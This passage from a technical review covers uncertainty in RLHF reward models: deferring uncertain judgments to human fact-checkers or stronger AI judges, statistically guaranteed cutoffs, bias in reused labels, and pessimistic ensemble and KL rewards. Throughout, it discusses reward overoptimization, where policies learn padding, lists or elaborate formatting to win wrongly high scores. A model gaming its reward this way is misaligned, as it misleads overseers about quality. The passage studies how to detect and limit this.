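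Real reviewers make mistakes, and an uncertainty estimate covers only $a_M$, not the reviewer's accuracy. If a reward model is 60% sure which of two proofs is correct and a mathematician would be right 90% of the time, review raises accuracy by 30 percentage points. The model may also be 60% sure which of two poems a person prefers because people split 60 to 40. No reviewer can predict a randomly chosen person's preference correctly more than 60% of the time in that case, so review gains nothing.

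The rule compares the reviewer's accuracy with the model's on the deferred cases, so their overall accuracy can be misleading. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still be worth consulting on the cases where the model does badly.

### A test with human fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found this pattern. It compared an AI fact-checker with human raters on 1,918 sentences that Gemini, Google's language model, had written in response to users. The AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict, using the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the confidence score.

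The raters were 475 paid participants whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and the majority decided. Sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower went to the raters:

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
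| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to raters | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

Of the 280 low-confidence sentences, the AI judged about 169 correctly and the raters about 200. A team that looked only at the overall averages would have missed this difference and had no reason to ask the raters. The 30 or so extra correct verdicts are 1.6% of the 1,918 sentences, which accounts for the rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

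At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings. The raters gave about 25 ratings an hour, so each extra correct verdict took roughly two hours of rater time. Under the deferral rule, that is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than two hours of rating. It probably isn't for one label among thousands in a training set, but it might be for a safety judgment before release.

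Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they measured the result on, so 89.3% is probably a little optimistic. A range of other cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain is less likely to be due to a lucky choice. They attribute it to the AI's confidence being fairly well calibrated and to human accuracy falling less than AI accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

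Reward models may not meet either condition. The AI in this study was a fact-checker that could search the web. Its confidence came from 50 runs, and each sentence it checked had a right answer. The study supports the deferral rule, but it doesn't show how much a reward model would gain from it.

### What to show reviewers of deferred cases

A reviewer of deferred cases sees mostly cases that the model finds hard, so the model's verdict is poor advice. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of showing it. They divided new ratings among ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are some of the results on the 280 low-confidence sentences, compared with the unaided group:

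| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No significant change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| AI verdict only | More accurate | No significant change |
| AI verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
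| Quotations, reasoning and AI verdicts | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| All of these, with confidence | More accurate (84%) | Less accurate |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. They accepted wrong verdicts on sentences they would have judged better alone, even though the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated and the raters had read warnings that the AI could be wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning made raters more accurate when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

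Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. The size of the gain is uncertain because the unaided group's figures in the table average about 67%, rather than 69.3%, when weighted by how often the AI was right. The quotations helped even on a set where the AI's verdicts were less accurate than the raters' own, so an AI can find useful evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

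The researchers then collected more ratings with the quotations display. The majority rating was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a later round, unaided raters' individual accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when low-confidence sentences went to these practised raters without any help. The quotations no longer helped them significantly, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters.

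A team that defers reward model judgments should therefore hide the model's score and preferred response, at least until the reviewer makes a first choice. A reward model doesn't produce search results, so the team would need a separate tool to find sources or run code. The team should also repeat the test as its reviewers gain experience, since a display that helps beginners may hinder experts.

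### Routing from a reward model to a stronger judge

People are too slow for most decisions inside a training run. In one run by Xu and colleagues, 21,363 pairs of responses needed a second judgment. Rating each pair once would take about 850 hours at the pace of Jain and colleagues' first group of raters. Xu and colleagues used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 instead. Their reward model, with the Gaussian process layer described earlier, produces an uncertainty factor for each pair, and a router sends every pair whose factor is above a cutoff to DeepSeek-R1.

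To find out whether the uncertainty factor picks useful cases, they compared it with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
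| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the gain from sending all of them, while sending a random 42.5% achieved 36%. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% achieved 69% of the gain when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 45% when they were chosen at random. The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing by uncertainty still gives higher accuracy in about the same time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

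The gains varied by subject, as expected from the deferral rule. In RM-Bench mathematics, where the reward model scored 59.5% and DeepSeek-R1 95.7%, sending the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 83.5%. On safety questions, the two scored 91.2% and 92.0%, so there was little to gain. On RewardBench's chat questions, the reward model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 95.5%, but combining them gave 98.3%. Like the human fact-checkers, DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly lower average but did better on the deferred cases.

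Xu and colleagues also used the router while training an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm rewarded each response according to its average score gap with the other three. When the router deferred a pair, the judge's verdict replaced the reward model's gap. A tie became a gap of 0, and a preference became a large gap corresponding to near certainty. For example, 99% certainty corresponds to a gap of 4.6. A wrong verdict from the judge can therefore affect the policy more than a typical reward model error would.

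Other language models then graded the trained policies on three benchmarks:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain, 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random, 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain, 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random, 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

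Choosing uncertain pairs did better in most comparisons, but this is much weaker evidence than the benchmark results because the differences are small and have no error bars. On Arena-Hard, sending 6.4% of pairs at random scored 1.6 points lower than sending none, a drop nearly as large as the best gain from sending uncertain pairs.

A newer test shows that routing can fail badly when a reward model is confidently wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared several inexpensive judges that pass uncertain pairs to GPT-6, including the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Li and colleagues used 96 labeled pairs to set the cutoff for the reward model, and accepted its verdict when its two scores differed by at least 4.

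On 1,340 RewardBench pairs, this combination was 2.8 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at about a fifth of the fee. On 270 pairs from JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers, it was 6.7 points less accurate, a net loss of 18 pairs. The whole loss must come from the 91 pairs on which the router accepted the reward model's verdict, so at least 18 of those verdicts were wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a score gap of 4 implies a preference probability of 98%. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the cutoff came from JudgeBench, so good results on RewardBench, the easier benchmark, made the problem hard to see.

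The main system Li and colleagues tested was JEV, a fast commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict without writing any text. It costs less than 1% as much per judgment as GPT-6. With a cutoff of 0.9, the router passed 31.5% of the combined 1,610 pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those that JEV had judged wrongly. The combination scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone.

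Deferral cannot correct an error that the router accepts, or one that both judges make. JEV misjudged 75 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-6 also misjudged 15 of those 75. On RM-Bench, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, compared with 1.5% when the better answer did. Policies often learn elaborate formatting to earn reward, so a router may accept more errors as training continues.

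### Setting a cutoff with a guarantee

A team that knows the costs can calculate its cutoff from the deferral rule. Otherwise it can choose an acceptable error rate and find a cutoff that achieves it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that limits how often people would disagree with the verdicts the system accepts:

$$P\big(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

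Here $\lambda$ is the cutoff and $\alpha$ is the tolerated disagreement rate. The statement holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of calibration cases. Unlike the average coverage of conformal sets, this guarantee covers only accepted verdicts, so deferred cases cannot be counted as agreements.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect human labels for a few hundred comparisons.
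2. Start with a strict cutoff and count how often the judge disagrees with people above it.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate.
4. Lower the cutoff and repeat until the limit exceeds $\alpha$, then keep the last cutoff that passed.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.10. One cutoff accepts 200 comparisons with 12 disagreements, a rate of 6%. The upper limit is about 9%, so the cutoff passes. A lower cutoff accepts 300 comparisons with 25 disagreements. The observed rate of 8.3% is below 10%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so this cutoff fails.

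Jung and colleagues applied this to a chain of three language models, starting with the small Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. Each model either gave a verdict or passed the comparison on. To estimate a model's confidence, they showed it a few choices by one annotator and asked for a verdict, repeated this for five annotators, and averaged the probabilities. On Reddit summaries, the chain met a 90% agreement target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone, using the lowest confidence cutoff with observed disagreement below 10%, met the target in only 47.5%.

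The chain judged 55.7% of the summary comparisons, and all three models declined the rest. In another dataset, of chatbot conversations, people also disagreed more about the cases the models declined. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases the models judged. A single reviewer's decision on a declined case would often reflect that person's taste rather than a settled answer.

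The models in these experiments are now old, but the procedure works with any judge. It also worked when Jung and colleagues calibrated it on responses from some chatbots and tested it on responses from others. Responses from a policy trained against the judge would be a harder test.

The procedure works best if disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where disagreement doesn't fall steadily and presents this as a weakness in the guarantee. But the guarantee should still hold if the list of cutoffs is fixed in advance, because the procedure only gets past the first unacceptable cutoff if that cutoff passes its own test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. A badly ordered confidence score should mainly make the procedure stop early and accept few cases.

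Jung and colleagues' results were nevertheless worse than the theorem guarantees. With newer judges and a target of 85% agreement, their confidence estimate met the target in 90.8% of runs on one dataset of instructions but only 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Part of the shortfall may be measurement error, since a run counts as a success only if agreement on its own test cases reaches 85%. This effect is probably too small to explain the 46.9%, so teams should test the cutoff on new labels before relying on the theorem.

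Jin and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from the judge's answers to many versions of the prompt. This raised the success rate on HH-RLHF only to 51.6%. The method also requires running the judge once for every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. With five annotators and five examples each, that is 155 runs per comparison, which removes much of the reason for starting with a judge that takes little compute.

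Li and colleagues chose a more modest goal for JEV: losing no more than two points of accuracy compared with the stronger judge alone. For each of $n$ labeled cases, let $d$ be 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. They choose the cutoff that accepts the most cases while satisfying

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the average and $s_d$ the standard deviation. If the combination loses two cases out of 100 and gains none, the average is −0.02, but the left side is −0.043, so the cutoff fails. With about 100 labels, this rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%, compared with using the average alone.

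In a live test on 570 pairs of two new kinds, the combination and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2%. The rule produced strict cutoffs, so the router sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. Because the rule compares the combination only with the stronger judge, the combination can satisfy the rule and still be poor if that judge is poor.

### Whether a stronger model judges better

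Li and colleagues found that GPT-6's advantage over JEV depended on the task. GPT-6 led by 28 points on logic puzzles, 14 on mathematics and 13 on code, all of which require the judge to work out the answer. On the quality of chat responses, JEV scored higher, with 86.1% to GPT-6's 83.9%. Deferring uncertain chat comparisons to GPT-6 could still help if it does better on those particular pairs, but a team can't assume it does just because GPT-6 is more capable in general.

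Research proposals are even harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a language model. The researchers discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic tasks.

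Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing gives a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a team can't reliably rank the models from these results. But the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model is a better judge of every kind of question.

The result may partly reflect how the models compared proposals. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those are among the 92 pairs, it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same prompt focus too much on how well each one answers the prompt. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the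 model used little computation and no web search.

Human experts are not a safe default either. The 77% estimate applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. On unfiltered pairs like those, a training lead could learn little from a single expert's verdict about what other experts think.

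Before relying on deferral, a team can take a few hundred cases that the reward model would defer, get careful labels from several people, and use those labels to compare the accuracy of the reward model, the stronger model and a single human reviewer on each subject. It can then send mathematics cases to the stronger model, for example, and keep the reward model's verdict on subjects where neither the stronger model nor the person is more accurate.

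### Reusing the returned labels

Xu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on the labels from deferred cases, but they did not test this. The labels should be informative because they cover responses that the current policy writes and that are unlike the reward model's training data. They are also a biased sample, because they come only from cases where the reward model's uncertainty was high.

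The bias is easiest to see when a team uses the labels to measure accuracy. Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 cases and the team defers 200 of them. The model is right on 60% of the deferred cases and 95% of the rest. Its accuracy measured on the returned labels is 60%, but its accuracy across all 1,000 cases is 88%. Calibration measured on the returned labels is wrong for the same reason.

Training on the labels returned for deferred cases can also teach the reward model the wrong preference. Suppose the model can represent only one general preference about length, and people prefer the longer response in 70% of deferred cases but only 40% of the others. The model learns from the returned labels that longer is better, although people prefer the longer response in only 46% of all cases. A more flexible model could learn when each preference applies, but it would still need examples of both.

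Confident errors never enter the sample of deferred cases. If a reward model scores lists higher with high confidence, the router never defers those comparisons, so no new label corrects the bias. Retraining on the deferred cases can then improve accuracy where the model was already uncertain without fixing its confident errors.

A random sample of accepted cases fixes most of this. If the team labels 5% of the 800 accepted cases, it gets 40 more labels. Each stands for 20 cases, so it receives a weight of 20, while each deferred case keeps a weight of 1. If the model is right on 38 of the 40, the estimated accuracy is

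$$\frac{200 \times 0.60 + 20 \times 38}{1000} = 0.88$$

With 40 labels, this estimate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a team that wants to detect small changes needs a larger sample. The same weights correct the training loss. Large weights make training noisier, so a team may prefer to limit them and accept some bias toward uncertain cases. The team should use the full weights when measuring accuracy or calibration, and should not train on the cases it uses for these measurements.

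The team should also record how each label was produced. If five reviewers split three to two, a training target of 0.6 preserves the disagreement, whereas recording only the majority teaches the model to be more certain than the reviewers were. The team should tag labels from a stronger model with that model's name, because a reward model trained on them can learn the stronger model's biases. Retraining on those labels can lower the reward model's uncertainty even if the labels are wrong, so the team should set the next cutoff using new labels from people.

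## Limiting policy optimization where the reward is uncertain

Retraining a reward model takes new labels, and until they arrive the policy keeps training on scores that are partly wrong. A developer can limit the damage by lowering each score in proportion to its uncertainty before the policy trains on it. Researchers call the lowered score a pessimistic reward.

### Why training finds the scores that are too high

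Picking high-scoring responses does no harm if the reward model's errors are equally large on every kind of response. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any difference in score then reflects a difference in quality, so higher-scoring responses still tend to be better.

As the sample grows, the quality of the top-scoring response falls when scoring errors are larger on unusual responses. Suppose 99 in 100 responses are ordinary, with a true quality of 0 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other one in 100 is unusual, with a true quality of −2 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. A sample of 10 responses usually contains no unusual ones. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100, and the best of these scores about 5.5, while the best ordinary response scores about 3.8. Picking the top score then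 gives a response of quality −2. Subtracting half the error variance from each score (4.5 for the unusual response and 0.5 for the ordinary one) leaves 1.0 and 3.3, so the ordinary response is selected.

Policy training makes the same selection in many small steps. In several common algorithms, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In the example from Pan and colleagues, a group of four responses averages 9.0, with a useful answer scoring 8.0 and a padded one wrongly scoring 20.0. That one wrong score causes training to reinforce the padded answer and suppress the useful one.

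### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning the scores of an ensemble into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda s^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score, $s^2$ is the variance across members, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 4 while two give it −1. The mean is 3.0, the minimum is −1, and the variance is 4.44, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the third rule gives 0.78. The minimum and the variance penalty both need centred scores.

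The right answer depends on how seriously to take the two dissenters. Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one formula, with a single number $b$ that controls the caution. Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards, which for an ensemble gives each member's score equal weight. Imagine an opponent who can replace $p$ with a less favorable distribution $Q$, but has to pay $b$ times the KL divergence between them, a measure of how far $Q$ is from $p$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

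$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}$$

The opponent's best choice shifts weight toward low scores:

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

Since $\log(Q^*/p) = -r/b - \log Z$, the opponent pays $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - b\log Z$. Adding the average reward $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ cancels the first term and leaves

$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big]$$

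With $b = 1$ in the ten-model example, the opponent raises the combined weight of the two models that disagree with the rest from 20% to 97%. This lowers the average to −0.87, and adding the penalty of 1.45 for changing the weights gives a pessimistic reward of 0.58.

A very large $b$ makes any change too expensive for the opponent, and the formula gives the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, changes cost nothing, and it gives the minimum. In between, one can expand it as

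$$\tilde r = \bar r - \frac{s^2}{2b} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6b^2} - \dots$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures skew and is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, everything after the variance term is zero, and the formula becomes the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$. This Gaussian shortcut works well for the ten models only when $b$ is large:

| $b$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian shortcut |
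|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −8.1 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −219 |

At $b = 1$ the shortcut is slightly too generous because it ignores the skew. Once $b$ is below about 0.56, it falls below −1, a reward lower than any of the ten models gave. (Coste and colleagues divide by ten instead of nine when they compute the variance, which would give 1.0 at $b=1$ and −7 at $b=0.2$.)

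Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default, because a small ensemble gives poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. They also suggest setting $b$ to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs move away from those of a reference model. That would remove the need to tune $\lambda$, but the implied value can be badly wrong. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would imply a $\lambda$ of 50, yet they report a training run with a $\lambda$ of 0.1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not match, so a developer should set them separately. The exact formula is just as easy to compute for an ensemble and never gives a score below the lowest member's.

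Uncertainty alone doesn't require lowering the reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a mirror-image formula, $b\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/b}]$, from a Bayesian calculation with no opponent. It raises the reward of uncertain responses, to 3.78 in the ten-model example at $b=1$. Lowering the reward is a choice to guard against wrongly high scores, and someone has to decide how much reward to give up for that protection.

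### The first experiments, in 2023

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to follow instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on these labels.

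They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. They saw no overoptimization with the minimum or the variance penalty, but they did with the mean when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was much worse.

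The setup favored ensembles. The gold model defined quality, so none of its biases could count as errors, but human labels have biases that every ensemble member learns.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got less encouraging results. During reinforcement learning, a larger reward model's scores for the policy often began to fall while the training reward was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models, but also in many cases with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. It was rarest when the members had different pretraining, occurring only with the smallest models. Scores from a separate language model used as a judge showed more of these declines than scores from the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensembles.

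Combining the scores more cautiously made little difference. The plain mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly, and only on summaries with smaller reward models. No rule for combining scores could remove errors that all the members shared. Besides the growth in lists and length, summaries copied twice as much text from the original post.

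### Policy training since then

Ono and colleagues compared several methods in 2026. A larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged how often each policy's responses beat reference answers. The variance penalty used three reward models, each smaller than the single model in the other columns, to keep the total size similar:

| Task and base model | Before training | No uncertainty method | Variance penalty | Zhang and colleagues | Ono and colleagues |
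|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

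The variance penalty made summaries worse in all four cases. On instructions it beat ordinary training, but ordinary training had made those policies worse, and the penalty left them about where they started. It may have helped mainly by keeping the policies from changing much. The small size of the reward models could explain some of this, although larger ones didn't help on summaries with Pythia 1B. Many of the variance penalty's figures come from a single run.

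Zhang and colleagues argue that penalizing each response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether people prefer long answers or short ones. A separate penalty lowers the scores of both, but they can't both be the less preferred option. Their method instead searches for the single plausible set of final-layer weights that gives the policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses. It did better than the variance penalty in four of the six cases above.

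Ono and colleagues object that a shared worst case can't distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones within a group. They ask how far the final-layer weights would have to move to reverse the sign of a response's advantage. If $A$ is the advantage and $d$ is the distance between the response's embedding and the group's average embedding, the answer is $\Delta = |A|/d$. They then multiply the advantage by

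$$1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a response with an advantage of 1 and a distance of 2 has a multiplier of 0.5, so it keeps half its influence. If its advantage is only 0.3, the multiplier is −0.67, and training makes the response less likely instead of more likely. The researchers choose $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of each batch gets a negative multiplier. In the Pythia 1B test that share was 40%, which is high for a method meant to be cautious. Because the share is fixed, an overseer also can't use the method to tell whether the reward model is becoming less reliable.

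The results were nonetheless the best in five of the six rows. On Pythia 1B summaries, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50% under ordinary training but stayed at around 60% with the researchers' method. They chose every method's settings using the final judge's win rates. A team training on human preferences would have to pay for comparisons to choose settings this way.

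### Pessimistic selection among sampled responses

A developer can also apply a penalty when picking the best of many responses, without training the policy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score.

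They sampled up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics problems. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any sample size, then the accuracy with 512 samples:

| Task | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
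| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. This result shows the weakness of the reward model more than the value of pessimism. Format may also explain part of the gain. In the paper's example, the wrong answer that the penalty rejected also ignored the required format, while the correct answer followed it.

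Larger predictors were worse at detecting unfamiliar responses, apparently because they predicted those responses well too. They halved the error on the reward model's representations, but final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for small predictors. Predicting a random network's output instead of the reward model's representation gave a final accuracy of at most 74.9%.

### Giving doubtful scores less influence

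Pan and colleagues leave the scores unchanged and treat the width of each response's conformal interval as a measure of noise. Let $N_i$ be the noise variance of response $i$, $\bar N$ the group's average noise variance, $\mu$ its average reward and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its rewards. The method estimates how much of that variance is real and shrinks each advantage accordingly:

$$S = \max(0,\ \sigma^2 - \bar N), \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{S}{S + N_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{S}}$$

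(A tiny constant added to $S$ prevents division by zero.) Standard training in this setting divides by $\sigma$ instead and has no first factor.

Pan and colleagues appear to make a mistake when they convert intervals to variances. For 90% intervals, they divide the full width by 1.645 and square the result to get $N_i$. But a 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing the full width by 1.645 doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. Using the half-width, which is how they define uncertainty earlier in the paper, would give the right variance.

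The difference matters. Return to the group with an average of 9.0, and suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 5 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three:

| | Standard advantage | Reweighted, half-width | Reweighted, full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer, score 20.0 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| Useful answer, score 8.0 | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

The mistake makes the method look more protective here, but it also discards good information. Once the true average noise exceeds a quarter of the variance in rewards, $S$ reaches zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group.

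Training makes the useful answer less likely under either version, because the method still subtracts the ordinary average, which the padded answer's score has raised. Weighting each score by $1/N_i$ would lower the average from 9.0 to about 5.5 and give the useful answer a positive advantage.

Disagreement among raters also widens the intervals, so the method reduces the influence of responses that divide people, even if the median rating is well known. All of this remains theoretical, since Pan and colleagues report only offline results and trained no policy with the reweighted advantages.

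### What pessimism costs

A penalty on uncertainty partly penalizes novelty. Suppose a new kind of answer scores 5 with a variance of 4, and a familiar one scores 4 with a variance of 0.5. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the new answer gets 3.0 and the familiar one 3.75, so the policy learns to avoid the new kind even if it is better. Nobody then labels such answers, and the uncertainty never falls. Labeling them breaks this cycle, and so does routing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, if that judge is better at them.

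More training doesn't necessarily remove the loss of quality. Liu and colleagues prove that if the calibration data and error rates stay fixed, the bias from their conformal bounds can persist however many unlabeled prompts the policy trains on. In the earlier DPO example, their method set a target preference probability of 0.87 even for pairs where 99% of judges might agree.

Penalizing disagreement among ensemble members does not correct errors that all the members share. The penalty can even steer the policy toward those errors, because it lowers the reward for responses on which the members disagree. Variance estimates from a small ensemble are also noisy, so a policy optimized against the penalized reward will tend to find responses whose variance is underestimated.

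### Comparison with a plain KL penalty

The KL penalty on a response does not depend on how uncertain the reward model is about that response. If training makes a response 20 times more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty is the coefficient times $\ln 20$, or about 0.03 with a coefficient of 0.01 and 0.60 with a coefficient of 0.2.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty is therefore too weak for some policies and too strong for others. They build the pessimism into the reward model. At each step, the current reward model picks the response it scores highest from several candidates. Training then lowers the scores of these picks relative to those of reference responses, while still requiring the model to fit the human comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the adjusted model's picks beat human-written summaries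 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. A policy trained on it without a KL penalty moved far from the reference model and still performed well, so distance from the reference is not in itself a sign of failure. But the adjusted model again outputs a single number, so an overseer can't see how much of a low score reflects caution and how much reflects low quality.

Other evidence favors keeping some KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001 on Pythia 1B, quality collapsed under both ordinary training and Ono and colleagues' method. With 0.005 or 0.01, their method did better than ordinary training at the same coefficient. Even at its best point, ordinary training was worse than their method was at the end, so stopping early was not a full substitute.

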